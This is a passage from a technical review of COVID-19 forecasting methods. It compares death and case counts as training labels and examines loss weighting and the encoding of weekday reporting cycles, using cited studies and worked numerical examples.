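The ratio of excess to reported deaths also varies widely around the global average. Belgrade had 1.07 excess deaths for every reported COVID-19 death, so the official count nearly matched the excess. The paper on India's death toll estimates about 2.4 million excess deaths there in 2021 alone and attributes most of them to unrecognized COVID-19. This estimate was possible only after the government released civil registration data, years late. Most of the forecasting research in this field comes from countries with better records, which account for a small part of the global toll. *Beyond death counts* finds 1.54 million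 excess deaths in 28 European countries from 2020 to 2023, about 7% of WHO's global figure.

### Whether the missing share stays constant

In *Retrospective evaluation of real-time estimates of global COVID-19 transmission trends*, Bhatia, Parag and colleagues (2023) relied mainly on deaths to estimate how fast the virus was spreading in 81 countries. They expected the share of deaths counted to vary less than the share of cases counted, both between countries and over time. This matters because undercounting does not affect growth rates if the share missed stays constant.

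That was a sensible choice for the study period, March to November 2020, when many countries were still expanding their testing, but it became less safe later. WHO's figures show nearly one additional excess death for every reported COVID-19 death in 2020 and about nine in 2023, so reported deaths fell as a share of excess deaths from a little over half to about a tenth. WHO attributes much of the early gap to indirect deaths and most of the later gap to underreporting as testing declined. If true deaths halve while completeness falls from 50% to 10%, reported deaths fall by 90%, and a model trained on them will greatly overestimate how fast the epidemic is declining.

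The relationship between reported COVID-19 deaths and excess mortality weakened even in Germany, which has good death registration. *Regional patterns of excess mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic* compares the two measures across the federal states. Their correlation was 0.96 in the first pandemic year, 0.89 in the second and 0.32 in the third, when it was no longer statistically significant. The correlation does not directly measure what share of COVID-19 deaths was reported. It could have been close to 1 even if every state had reported only half of its COVID-19 deaths, and a rise in deaths from other causes could have weakened it in the third year. But by then, a modeller could no longer assume that states with more reported COVID-19 deaths also had more excess deaths.

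New definitions can also change the share abruptly. Cornish and colleagues report that in spring 2020 the United Kingdom began counting deaths outside hospitals, New York added untested people who were presumed to have died of COVID-19, and Japan added deaths that officials were still verifying.

Case reporting also changed over time. Nursing homes in the United States did not have to report cases until 8 May 2020, and many infections later went uncounted because people tested at home. ASPE thinks the share of unreported cases probably stabilized in between, once tests were consistently available. When that share is stable, case counts may give a better estimate of infection growth than death counts do.

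Even a complete count of deaths can give a wrong estimate of infections, because the share of infected people who die also changes. ASPE attributes the fall in American deaths per case to better treatment, a shift of infections towards younger people, and vaccination. Age alone can have a large effect. If 5% of infected older people and 0.1% of infected younger people die, the overall fatality rate is 1.08% when 20% of the infected are older, and 0.59% when 10% are. Deaths would fall by 45% between the two cases, even if the number of infections stayed the same and officials recorded every death.

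Fewer people really are dying, so this drop is not a label error for a model that only forecasts deaths. It leads to errors when a model uses deaths to estimate infections and assumes constant fatality. One of the three models that Bhatia and colleagues combined allows for changes in fatality by repeatedly estimating the ratio of deaths to earlier reported cases. That ratio also falls when testing finds more mild infections. The model can therefore forecast deaths without a separate estimate of fatality, but the ratio alone does not show whether the disease has become less deadly.

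### Noise in small counts

Deaths are much rarer than cases, so death counts vary more by chance relative to their size. If counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation is the square root of the expected count. In a state that expects 10,000 cases and 100 deaths in a week, the standard deviation is 1% of the expected count for cases and 10% for deaths. In a county that expects 400 cases and 4 deaths, the figures are 5% and 50%.

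Suppose infections in the county rise enough to increase both expected counts by 20%, to 480 cases and 4.8 deaths. The increase of 80 cases is 2.7 times the standard deviation of the difference between two such weeks, so it will usually be noticeable. The increase of 0.8 deaths is only 0.27 times the corresponding standard deviation, so it will rarely be noticeable. Even if the death count includes every COVID-19 death in the county, it may be nearly useless for detecting a change within a week.

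Cases lose much of this advantage in large places, because larger counts average out chance variation but not irregular reporting. With the negative binomial distribution and dispersion parameter of 10 used earlier, the standard deviation in the state is about 32% of the count for cases and 33% for deaths. In the county, it is 32% for cases and 59% for deaths. The better signal can therefore differ between a national model and a county model, even if both use the same source.

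Bhatia and colleagues found the same pattern in their death forecasts. The average error one week ahead was 0.4 times the observed count. It was larger when deaths were few, and it grew in proportion to how much the reported deaths varied within the week. They suggest that the error may be larger with few deaths because a small miss is a large relative error when the count is low, because estimates of the reproduction number are less stable, or both.

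### How old the information is

Suppose a case enters the published count 10 days after infection and a death 24 days after. If infections double every week, they are now 2.7 times as high as when the people in today's case count caught the virus, and 10.8 times as high as when the people in today's death count did. If a lockdown then makes infections fall from 1 November, reported cases start to fall around 11 November and deaths around 25 November.

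This delay does little harm when a model reconstructs an earlier wave, because the model can shift the deaths back by the usual interval. The delay matters at the end of the series, where the forecast begins. In this example, the death count does not yet include anyone infected in the past 24 days, so the model needs cases or another signal to track the epidemic over that period. Published death counts may need fewer revisions than many other signals, but they can still reflect old infections.

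### Forecast errors for deaths and cases

If deaths were the better label, one might expect models to forecast them more accurately than cases. Google's model forecast both, which allows a direct comparison. Arık and colleagues issued daily 28-day forecasts over eight weeks ending in January 2021 and scored them against the reported counts once those came in. The table gives the average percentage errors. New counts cover only the 28 days, while cumulative counts also include everything before.

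| Place and count | Deaths | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| United States, new | 7.1% | 18.6% |
| US states, new | 24.2% | 37.8% |
| United States, cumulative | 1.4% | 9.2% |
| US states, cumulative | 5.4% | 9.2% |
| US counties, cumulative | 25.1% | 12.8% |
| Japan, new | 28.8% | 26.7% |
| Japan, cumulative | 9.8% | 9.1% |

The national figures compare sums over all locations, while the state and county figures average the percentage error of each place.

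Forecast errors are smaller for deaths than for cases in the United States as a whole and in its states. In Japan the two are nearly equal, with overlapping uncertainty intervals. In American counties the errors are larger for deaths, but chance alone could produce much of that reversal. For example, a county might have 6 past deaths with 2 more expected, and 600 past cases with 200 more expected. Even a perfect model would have a much larger percentage error for deaths there, because the standard deviation of new deaths is 1.4, or 18% of the expected total of 8, while the standard deviation of new cases is 14, or less than 2% of the expected total of 800.

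The county result reverses again under another measure in the same study. Arık and colleagues counted the places where the cumulative forecast missed by less than 10% or by fewer than 100 events. For deaths, 86% of counties passed, compared with 55% for cases. A county with 8 deaths will almost certainly pass, because its forecast would have to reach 108 to fail.

Arık and colleagues attribute their weaker case forecasts to inconsistent testing and reporting. Their design probably contributed too, because they tuned the model for cumulative deaths and gave case errors less weight. They acknowledge that tuning for cases might improve those forecasts. For cumulative deaths, their model had a lower mean absolute error than 32 of 33 competitors, but its ranking for cases was lower and more variable. Poor case data affected every team, so the data alone do not explain the lower ranking, although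 noisy labels do make rankings more random.

In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez and colleagues evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases submitted to the Forecast Hub between July 2020 and December 2021. They compared each team's forecasts with a baseline that repeats the latest week's count and adds a range of uncertainty based on past changes. For states and territories, only 7 of 22 teams had a better weighted interval score than this baseline. These results do not support the abstract's statement that most case forecasts beat the baseline.

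The forecasts were least reliable during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, when people most needed them. Fewer than half of the reported counts in those phases fell inside the 95% prediction intervals. CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021 after repeated failures of this kind. Forecasts were also generally worse for small places than for large ones.

Death forecasts did better than case forecasts. Cramer and colleagues found that 18 of 27 models beat a similar baseline for weekly deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. The Hub's ensemble had a relative WIS of 0.61, meaning its error was 39% lower than the baseline's after adjusting for the difficulty of the forecasts. Its 95% intervals contained 90% of the reported counts. But death forecasts also tended to be too low while deaths rose and too high while they fell. During waves in North Dakota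 and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of the counts.

The two evaluations cover slightly different periods. The case evaluation includes the start of the Omicron wave, when case forecasts were at their worst, and the death evaluation ends before it. Some of the gap between their results may come from this difference in periods.

*A seq2seq model to forecast the COVID-19 cases* (Zhang-James, Hess and colleagues, 2021) reports the opposite result for a county model. The model is a recurrent neural network that uses 90 days of data to forecast the next 30. The researchers trained it on 1,983 counties and tested it on 399 others. Agreement between forecasts and reported counts, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.47 for cases and 0.32 for deaths. Part of the difference came from an irregularity in how Passaic County, New Jersey, reported deaths on 25 June 2020. Excluding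 that county raised the figure for deaths to 0.38, still below the figure for cases.

The median relative error was −0.04 for cases and −0.89 for deaths, and Zhang-James and colleagues conclude that their model seriously underpredicted deaths. Some of this error may come from the measure. Relative error divides by the reported count, so it is undefined when that count is zero. If a county has one death every 70 days, a model that correctly predicts the long-run average gives 0.014 deaths a day. The researchers used a seven-day average as the label, which is 0.143 for the week that includes the death, so the relative error that week is −0.90. In the other nine weeks the label is zero and the relative error is undefined. An unbiased model can therefore have a median relative error close to −0.89.

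### Why an easier forecast does not mean a truer count

Deaths are easier to forecast partly because reported cases give early warning of them. Suppose 1.5% of reported cases die, typically two weeks after the report. If a state reports 10,000 cases this week, a forecaster can expect about 150 deaths from them around two weeks later. Cases have no equally clear early signal in ordinary health data, because infections don't show up there until someone takes a test.

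Of the 28 Forecast Hub death models that Cramer and colleagues compared, 24 used case data. One of the other four was the ensemble, which used case data indirectly through its members. The remaining three, two of them deliberately simple, did no better than the baseline. Three models are too few to measure how much case data helped, but Lopez and colleagues also think that case data probably help explain why death forecasts were better. If so, the accuracy of death forecasts is partly evidence that case counts are informative.

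A smooth series can also be easy to forecast but badly wrong. Suppose a county's only laboratory can confirm at most 200 cases a day. Infections rise from 2,000 to 8,000 a day, but the published count stays at 200. A model that repeats yesterday's count has zero error but misses the fourfold increase in infections. If the county then opens more laboratories and the count starts to follow infections, the labels improve but the same model's error rises. Death counts can have the same problem where a fixed number of staff process certificates, or where officials count only deaths in a few hospitals.

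Conversely, a correct count of rare deaths can be almost impossible to forecast.

To determine whether death counts are more accurate than case counts, modellers need to compare each with measurements that do not depend on it, such as excess mortality for deaths and antibody surveys for infections. These data take time to collect, so modellers can use them to correct counts from past waves but rarely those from the current week. Forecast scores cannot replace these measurements, because they compare predictions with the reported counts rather than with the actual numbers of infections and deaths.

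## Weighting cases and deaths in the loss

Case counts reflect more recent infections and death counts are usually more complete, so many modellers train on both. They choose how much errors on each contribute to the loss by setting loss weights, which are numbers that multiply the errors on one signal, place or date.

### Google's objective

For each published count, Google's model adds this amount to its loss:

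λ × I / S × exp(tz) × (y − ŷ)²

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| λ | Signal weight, a fixed number for each published series |
| I | Availability mask, 1 if a count exists for that day and 0 if not |
| S | Sum of all the available counts in the series |
| exp(tz) | Recency factor, where t is the number of days since training data began |
| (y − ŷ)² | Squared difference between the reported and predicted counts |

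The labels are running totals and S is their sum, so a state that averages 3,000 cumulative deaths over 100 days has an S of 300,000. The constant z sets how quickly old errors lose influence. If z is 0, all days count equally, and if it is 0.05, an error today counts twice as much as the same error two weeks ago.

For 14-day forecasts, the objective adds these amounts over every 14-day window in the training period. In the formula as printed, a day in the middle of the series belongs to 14 windows but the last day belongs to only one, which works against the recency factor. The last day outweighs the day 13 days earlier only if z is above about 0.2.

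The full objective also contains penalties that do not depend on the labels. Arık and colleagues penalize location biases, abrupt changes in acceleration, and reproduction numbers above 5. The later version adds a penalty if the model learns that more mobility lowers transmission or that restrictions raise it. These terms limit how much a reporting fault can distort the fitted model. For example, if the model could match a backlog only with a reproduction number of 8, the penalty would increase the loss for that fit.

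### Partial teacher forcing

A compartmental model calculates each day from the day before, so its errors build up. If it overestimates the daily growth factor by 2%, its count is about seven times too high after 100 days. Teacher forcing prevents this in training by starting each day from the reported count instead of the model's own prediction. But a real forecast has no future reports to start from, and a model trained only this way is never trained on predictions that contain its own earlier errors.

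Arık and colleagues therefore mix the two:

starting value = (1 − ν) × reported count + ν × predicted count

When ν is 0.25, a reported total of 100 deaths and a prediction of 120 give a starting value of 105. Where no count exists, the formula printed in both papers returns the missing count, which must be an error. Presumably the model uses its own prediction there. During the final stage, fine-tuning, ν is 1 for the most recent days, so the model trains from its own predictions, as it would when forecasting.

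Removing partial teacher forcing raised the model's MAE for state deaths from 32.9 to 792.6 on one test date, from 23.8 to 1,903.8 on another, and from 26.5 to 1,289.7 on a third. The 2020 paper does not specify whether the model without partial teacher forcing started from predictions alone or from reports alone. Arık and colleagues report that, in the later version, partial teacher forcing improved the MAPE by 34.9% for deaths and 9.6% for cumulative cases. That is still the largest gain from any component they tested.

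Teacher forcing also changes how a backlog affects training. Suppose the model has a running total of 10,100 deaths when a backlog lifts the reported total to 10,800. Without forcing, the model stays about 700 deaths below the reported total on every later day, and the loss penalizes the gap each time. With forcing at ν = 0.25, the next day starts from 10,625, so the gap falls to 175, then to 44 the day after. However, if the 10,800 is a mistake, most of the error enters the model's total just as quickly.

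Removing the fine-tuning stage raised the error on the same three dates to 94.1, 78.7 and 65.8, so the most recent labels mattered a great deal. But these tests used data that health departments had since revised. The newest labels available in June 2020 were less reliable, so fine-tuning on them may have helped less.

### Equal weights for cases and deaths

Both Google papers say that deaths get more weight than cases, but both list the same λ, 0.1, for deaths and confirmed cases. Hospitalizations get 0.01, and intensive care, ventilators and recoveries get 0.001 each.

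The division by S might explain the discrepancy. Suppose a state's running totals average 100,000 cases and 3,000 deaths over the same period, which makes S about 33 times larger for cases. (The numbers are invented, and neither paper makes this calculation.) An error of 100 people has the same square in both series, so after the division it counts about 33 times more for deaths. An error of 10% is 10,000 cases or 300 deaths, with squares of 100,000,000 and 90,000, so after the division it counts about 33 times more for cases.

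The table shows which signal's error counts more under this loss and three others, with equal λ throughout.

| Loss | Error of 100 people | Error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Equal | Cases, 1,111 times |
| Squared error / series total (Google) | Deaths, 33 times | Cases, 33 times |
| Absolute error / series total | Deaths, 33 times | Equal |
| Squared error / square of series total | Deaths, 1,111 times | Equal |

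The loss therefore weights deaths more heavily than cases per person, but less heavily per percentage point of error. Percentage errors better show which signal dominates, because a model that is off by 10,000 cases is unlikely to be off by 10,000 deaths. The later version's average state errors were 9.2% for cumulative cases and 5.4% for cumulative deaths. With those errors, the cases in this example would contribute 97 times as much to the loss as the deaths. For a 10% error to count equally in both, λ would have to be 33 times higher for deaths than for cases.

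The formula in the 2021 paper differs from the one in the 2020 paper by placing the count outside the fraction, so the squared error appears to be multiplied by the count instead of divided by the total. Read that way, an error of 100 people would count 33 times as much for cases as for deaths, and an error of 10% would count about 37,000 times as much. The placement is almost certainly a typesetting error, because the count's index has no meaning outside the sum in the denominator. Either way, the printed formula does not support the claim that deaths get more weight.

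The claim could be true in another sense, since deaths have ten times the λ of hospitalizations. Arık and colleagues also optimized their models for cumulative deaths, which can favor deaths in the choice between trained models, whatever the weights in the loss.

Both papers add that the results are "not highly sensitive" to the weights, but neither lists the values the researchers tried. The claim is plausible for a flexible model. If a model can match cases and deaths exactly, the loss is zero for any weights. The weights matter only when improving the fit to one signal worsens the fit to the other. Google's model can adjust its diagnosis rates to fit cases and its death rates to fit deaths, so it has fewer of these trade-offs than a model with a few fixed rates.

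When a model is fitted to cases and deaths together without correcting for their difference in scale, a poor fit to deaths may barely affect the loss. *Measuring the Change in European and US COVID-19 Death Rates* (2020) fitted a simpler model, with a single death rate, to cumulative cases and deaths in this way. By late summer the model fitted deaths badly, but this added little to the total error because there were so few deaths compared with cases. Adding a second death rate hardly changed the fitted case curves for Washington State and Belgium.

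Bathwal, Tirumala and colleagues (2020), in *Ensemble Machine Learning Methods for Modeling COVID19 Deaths*, report that an unweighted loss gave poor results for a compartmental model of US counties because cases far outnumbered deaths. They instead gave more weight to cases in counties at an early stage, where death counts were very noisy, and to deaths in counties with severe outbreaks. They give no figures for the improvement.

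Another way to remove the scale is to divide the absolute error by the series total, as *Impact of pandemic fatigue on the spread of COVID-19* (2021) does. If a modeller applies this loss to both cases and deaths, a 10% error counts the same for each. This equal weighting is only a neutral starting point, because it doesn't account for which signal is noisier.

### Weighting by noise

Statisticians have a standard rule for combining measurements of unequal quality. Suppose two signals each give an unbiased estimate of the number of infections, with independent errors. The standard deviation is 20% for the first and 10% for the second. If the first gets a share w of the weight and the second gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined estimate is

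400w² + 100(1 − w)²

The variance is smallest where its slope, 800w − 200(1 − w), is zero. This gives w = 0.2, so the two weights are 0.2 and 0.8, a ratio of 1 to 4. The rule is called inverse-variance weighting because each signal's weight is proportional to one divided by its variance. A squared-error loss with these weights has its minimum at the same estimate.

The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 8.9%. With equal weights it would be 11.2%, which is higher than that of the second signal alone. Adding a noisy signal can therefore make the estimate less precise if its weight is too high.

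The rule changes if the errors are correlated, as when one understaffed office reports both cases and deaths. In this example, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors lowers the best weight for the noisier signal to zero. Errors in running totals are also correlated from one day to the next because each miscount carries over, so the labels give the model less information than the same number of labels with independent errors would.

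Cases and deaths also measure different quantities. To compare them, a model has to convert both into infections using ascertainment rates, fatality rates and delays, and errors in those conversions add to the noise.

### Learned weights

Modellers rarely know the noise in advance, but they can estimate it during training. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, developed a widely used method for image models that perform several tasks at once. For two tasks with squared errors L₁ and L₂, the loss is

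L₁ / (2σ₁²) + L₂ / (2σ₂²) + log σ₁ + log σ₂

Training adjusts σ₁ and σ₂, the estimated noise in each task, along with the model's other parameters. Raising σ₁ reduces the weight on the first task. The logarithms stop both σ values from growing without limit, which would shrink both task weights toward zero.

For fixed L₁ and L₂, the loss is lowest when σ₁² equals L₁ and σ₂² equals L₂. If L₁ and L₂ are mean squared errors of 400 and 100, the weights are 1/800 and 1/200, or 1 to 4 as before. Substituting these values into the loss leaves half the sum of log L₁ and log L₂, plus a constant. Halving the squared error on either task lowers the loss by the same amount, whatever units the task uses. The method would therefore remove the difference in scale between cases and deaths without anyone choosing a divisor.

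Unlike Google's epidemic model, the image model that Kendall and colleagues tested was extremely sensitive to hand-set loss weights. In two experiments that combined depth estimation with another task, the best hand-set weights gave depth errors of 0.573 and 0.600 pixels. Learned weights gave 0.533 and 0.539, and training on depth alone gave 0.640. *Trend-Aware Multi-Task Learning for Short-Term Energy Forecasting* (2025) applies learned weights to time series, using them to balance a model's predictions of trends and values.

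In epidemic data, though, σ measures how badly the model fits the labels, which can be easy to fit even when they are wrong. In the earlier example of a laboratory that confirms at most 200 cases a day, a model can match the flat series almost perfectly, so σ shrinks towards zero and the weight becomes very large. The method would then give the most influence to a series that no longer tracks the epidemic.

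### Weights inside a likelihood

Models with an explicit noise distribution often have no λ. They are fitted by maximizing the likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the reported counts. The noise distribution determines how heavily each error is penalized. For small errors, the penalty is approximately the squared error divided by twice the variance.

For a negative binomial distribution with expected count μ and dispersion parameter φ, dividing a squared percentage error by the relative variance gives it a weight of

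1 / (1/μ + 1/φ)

Under a Poisson distribution, the second term disappears and the weight is μ. The table shows the results of both formulas for the weekly counts used earlier for a state and a county, with φ = 10.

| Label | Expected count | Poisson weight | Negative binomial weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| State cases | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10.0 |
| State deaths | 100 | 100 | 9.1 |
| County cases | 400 | 400 | 9.8 |
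| County deaths | 4 | 4 | 2.9 |

Under the Poisson distribution, a given percentage error counts 100 times more for cases than for deaths in both the state and the county. Under the negative binomial, it counts almost equally for cases and deaths in the state, and about 3.4 times more for cases in the county. The choice of distribution therefore also sets the relative weights of cases and deaths. Google's division by the series total resembles the Poisson choice, which treats large counts as very precise, although reported cases rarely are.

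*Dynamics-informed deconvolutional neural networks for super-resolution identification of regime changes* (2022) trains a network on daily deaths with a Poisson likelihood, but divides each day's term by one plus the expected deaths. This changes the implicit weights to suit the paper's goal of detecting changes in growth rates, which do not depend on the size of the epidemic. With the division, a 10% error on a day with 1,000 deaths counts almost the same as a 10% error on a day with 100, instead of ten times as much.

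### What weights cannot correct

All these methods reduce the effect of random noise, but none removes bias. Suppose there are 1,000 infections. The model overestimates ascertainment, so its estimate from case data is only 500, with a standard deviation of 50. Its estimate from death data is correct at 1,000, but with a standard deviation of 200. Inverse-variance weighting gives the case estimate 16 times the weight of the death estimate. The combined estimate is 529, which looks precise but is nearly 50% too low.

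A modeller who knew the size of the bias could remove it entirely by doubling the case-based estimate. Adding the squared bias of 250,000 to the variance of the case estimate would reduce the weight on cases to about 14% and raise the combined estimate to 931, but would leave some of the bias in place.

A fixed λ chosen in one period would also be wrong in another, because the relative quality of case and death counts changed as testing expanded and later declined. Bathwal and colleagues varied the weights with the severity of a county's outbreak, which accounts for the noise in small death counts but not for changes in testing policy. A modeller could vary the weights by date instead, but would first have to know when reporting changed.

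Raising the weight on deaths also favors older information. Suppose a lockdown halts the growth of infections, and three weeks later reported cases are falling by 20% a week while deaths are still doubling. A crude model that averages the two growth rates, weighting deaths 4 to 1 over cases, estimates growth of 76% a week. With the weights reversed, it estimates 4%. A model with correct delays would avoid this error, but with little weight on cases it would have to extrapolate over the past three weeks.

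### Training on deaths alone

The most extreme way to favor deaths is to set the weight on cases to zero. YYG, which outperformed Google's model in June 2020, did this. According to its documentation, *COVID-19 Death Forecasting*, the only data it used were population and daily deaths from Johns Hopkins.

YYG first smoothed the daily deaths, so 0 deaths on one day and 300 on the next became 150 on each. It then ran an epidemic simulator with many combinations of parameters, such as the fatality rate and the reproduction number before and after a lockdown. The combinations with the lowest mean squared error on daily deaths had the most influence on the forecast. YYG's developer also tried absolute errors, ratios and mixtures of these, but squared error performed best on later data.

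Arık and colleagues give these mean absolute errors for 14-day forecasts of state deaths in 2020:

| Forecast date | Google | YYG |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May | 35.8 | 46.5 |
| 26 May | 29.4 | 37.7 |
| 2 June | 32.8 | 26.5 |
| 9 June | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| 16 June | 31.4 | 32.1 |
| 23 June | 63.8 | 64.2 |
| 30 June | 46.5 | 35.1 |

Google's model did better on four dates and YYG on three. Their averages are almost the same, 38.4 for Google and 37.8 for YYG. A model trained on deaths alone could therefore match one trained on six signals, at least when forecasting deaths two weeks ahead in early summer 2020. Most people who die within two weeks are already infected, so recent case data should matter least for this forecast. The models also differ in almost every other respect, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of ignoring cases.

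Some modellers still fit their models to reported deaths by least squares. *SEIHRDV* (2025), which divides the Italian population by age, estimates COVID-19 transmission this way.

### Adding cases to a model of deaths

*Weekly Sequential Bayesian Updating Improves Prediction of Deaths* (Avelar, del Coco and colleagues, 2021), a study from Brazil, comes closer to a controlled test. It started from an Imperial College London model that infers infections from deaths alone. The researchers had been running the model every week for the state of Santa Catarina and noticed that it missed major turns in the epidemic. Its worst errors came during or just after peaks in deaths, when it estimated that infections were still growing although reported cases were already falling.

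They built four versions that also fit reported cases, with a negative binomial likelihood for each signal. Two of them estimate an under-reporting parameter, the number of infections per reported case, for each of seven regions. Two versions increase the latest counts to allow for late reports. The researchers simulated weekly forecasts from the end of May 2020 to the end of January 2021, using only the data available each week. The table shows the root mean squared error for deaths, averaged over the regions.

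| Signals | Under-reporting parameter | Allowance for late reports | 7 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | No | No | 2.55 | 5.79 |
| Deaths and cases | No | No | 2.48 | 3.14 |
| Deaths and cases | Yes | No | 2.29 | 2.92 |
| Deaths and cases | No | Yes | 2.31 | 3.02 |
| Deaths and cases | Yes | Yes | 2.28 | 3.05 |

In Avelar and colleagues' 30-day averages, most of the improvement came from adding cases, which lowered the error from 5.79 to 3.14. Adding the under-reporting parameter as well lowered it only to 2.92. In the versions that allow for late reports, the parameter slightly increased the 30-day error. Avelar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the parameter greatly benefited the model.

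One reason may be that the versions without the parameter partly account for under-reporting. They treat reported cases as all infections, but they also use the fatality rate among reported cases, which is higher than the rate among all infected people. If one infection in five is reported, the model has a fifth of the infections and five times the fatality rate, so it still predicts the right number of deaths. This works as long as the share of infections that are reported stays constant.

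The under-reporting parameter mattered more in some regions than in others. In Grande Oeste, adding case counts raised the 7-day error from 1.52 to 2.93 without the parameter, but only to 1.64 with it. The model estimated fewer than 2.5 infections per reported case there and close to 7.5 in Foz do Rio Itajaí. The researchers had initially assumed 11.5 for every region, so the data changed the estimates considerably. But allowing for late reports, without the parameter, also reduced the error in Grande Oeste to 1.60, so under-reporting may not have been the main problem there.

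The large gain from adding cases is not due to the case data alone, because the new versions also use the share of people still susceptible as a covariate, which the deaths-only version lacks. Still, the deaths-only model failed just after peaks, when the lag between infections and deaths should reduce accuracy most.

### Asymmetric losses

The loss can also weight overestimates and underestimates differently. A hospital that prepares for too few patients may run out of beds, while one that prepares for too many wastes money and staff time.

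The pinball loss, which Bathwal and colleagues used, can penalize low and high forecasts differently. For a chosen quantile q between 0 and 1, it multiplies the error by q if the forecast is too low and by 1 − q if it is too high. With q at 0.9, a forecast 50 deaths too low adds 45 to the loss, and one 50 deaths too high adds 5. The expected loss is then lowest when the reported count has a 90% chance of being at or below the forecast. Bathwal and colleagues trained networks for nine values of q, from 0.1 to 0.9, to predict a range of possible deaths instead of a single number.

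Arık and colleagues tried penalizing underprediction and overprediction differently in their single-number forecasts, but found no consistent improvement in overall accuracy. This is unsurprising, because an asymmetric loss moves the forecast away from the center of the likely range. That shift helps when one kind of error does more harm than the other, but ordinary accuracy measures don't measure this benefit.

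A loss that looks symmetric can also favor low forecasts. If the true count is 1,000, forecasts of 2,000 and 500 are both off by a factor of two, but the high forecast has four times the squared error because it misses by 1,000 rather than 500. *Backtesting the predictability of COVID-19* (2020) therefore uses the difference between logarithms, which is practically the same size for both forecasts.

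Penalizing low forecasts more heavily than high ones is a poor way to correct for undercounting. It raises the predictions, but the size of the increase depends on how widely the reported counts vary, not on how many deaths are missing. If a health department misses 40% of deaths and its reported counts vary very little, even the 90% quantile would be only slightly above the reported count.

### An untested choice

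No published experiment seems to have varied only the relative weight of cases and deaths and measured the effect on forecasts. The closest thing is the statement by Bathwal and colleagues about their unweighted loss. A proper test would train one model several times on the same data vintages, changing only the ratio of the weights. It would need to cover both rising and falling epidemics, since a heavier weight on deaths should do the most harm just after the trend reverses. It would also need to score cases and deaths separately, because a heavier weight on deaths could improve one forecast and worsen the other.

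Data for comparing loss weights are hard to find. *EpiCastBench* (2026), which assembles epidemic datasets with several related series, notes that comprehensive collections like this are still scarce. *Beyond Single-Pathogen Forecasts* (2026) predicts the combined hospital burden of influenza, COVID-19 and RSV from federal, state and hospital data. Its complete dataset is not public because it includes restricted records from South Carolina, so outsiders cannot repeat the training with other loss weights.

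Some recent models avoid the choice by using the second signal as an input instead of a label. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) found that adding data on influenza-like illness consistently reduced errors in forecasts of hospitalizations several weeks ahead, and that hospitalization data also improved forecasts of influenza-like illness. An input needs no λ, because the model learns how much to rely on it from how well it predicts the label. However, reporting errors in the input still affect the forecast, and the loss measures error only against the remaining label.

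Other recent work weights errors by place rather than by signal. *Genomic-Informed Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Spatiotemporal Avian Influenza Outbreak Forecasting* (2025) trains its model with more weight on squared errors where there are more infections, to help it predict large outbreaks accurately. The weights do not depend on how reliable each place's counts are.

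## Encoding weekdays and changes over time

A loss weight can reduce the influence of Sunday's count, but it cannot correct for the count being low every Sunday. To correct for that, the model needs a representation of time, called a temporal encoding. The simplest case is the working week. Laboratories process fewer tests at weekends and many offices publish less, so daily counts dip and then recover. The dip does not always fall on the same days. *Curating a COVID-19 Data Repository and Forecasting County-Level Death Counts* (Altieri, Barter and colleagues, 2020) reports that deaths in American county data from 2020 were under-reported on Sundays and Mondays.

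### Five ways to handle the weekly cycle

A place with a steady 100 cases a day might report 110 each day from Monday to Friday, 80 on Saturday and 70 on Sunday. The table compares five ways to handle this pattern. In it, y(t) is the reported count and μ(t) is the model's expected count.

| Method | Formula | Extra parameters | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly total | Sum of seven daily counts | 0 | One label a week instead of seven |
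| 7-day average | [y(t) + y(t − 1) + … + y(t − 6)] / 7 | 0 | Lags by about three days |
| Indicator variables | log μ(t) = trend + one constant for each weekday except a reference day | 6 | Needs several weeks of data |
| Sine and cosine pair | log μ(t) = trend + a sin(2πt/7) + b cos(2πt/7) | 2 per pair | One pair is too smooth for a weekend dip |
| Weekday factor | μ(t) = factor for that weekday × expected count without a weekly cycle | 6 | Needs several weeks of data |

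A weekly total removes the cycle completely here, because every week adds up to 700. However, if the weeks end on Saturday, the newest total available on a Friday is six days old. A 7-day average updates daily but describes conditions about three days earlier. When cases double every week, the average is 24% below the current level. Neighboring averages share six of their seven counts, so 28 daily averages contain much less independent evidence than 28 separate labels would.

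The other three methods keep the daily counts and model the weekly cycle. Whether they add or multiply the weekday effect matters because the size of the dip changes with the number of cases. If reports fall 30% on Sundays, an indicator that subtracts 30 cases is correct at 100 cases a day, but at 1,000 a day the dip is 300. Using logarithms, as in the table, makes the dip a fixed percentage, so the six indicators have the same effect as a weekday factor.

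Sine and cosine waves suit cycles that change gradually, such as seasons, but weekends begin and end abruptly. In this example, the best-fitting single pair of sine and cosine waves predicts 118 cases on Wednesday, 97 on Friday and 83 on Sunday, and accounts for 63% of the variation between weekdays. Two pairs account for 95%. Three pairs fit the pattern exactly but need six parameters, the same number as weekday indicators.

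### A weekday factor in the observation model

Goldwasser (2026), in *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters*, explains how to estimate the weekday factors in ConvRt, the program for estimating reproduction numbers. The method alternates between two steps. With the infections held fixed, it calculates each weekday's factor:

factor = total reported on that weekday / total expected on that weekday

If the model predicts 100, 110, 120 and 130 cases on four Sundays, 460 in all, and the published counts add up to 322, the Sunday factor is 322/460, or 0.7. The second step holds the factors fixed and improves the estimate of transmission. The two steps repeat until the fit stops improving.

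The seven weekday factors need one constraint, because doubling them all and halving the infections gives the same expected counts. Goldwasser sets their product to one. Setting their average to one instead, as in the observation equation used earlier, would change the estimated infections by about 1.5% in the example above. This change would not affect the reproduction number, because a constant factor cancels out.

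To forecast next Sunday's reports, the model predicts the epidemic as usual and multiplies the result by Sunday's factor, 0.7. It does not use the low count to calculate who infects whom. The model estimates each weekday's factor from all past observations for that weekday, so Goldwasser expects the factor's uncertainty to be small and leaves it out of the confidence intervals.

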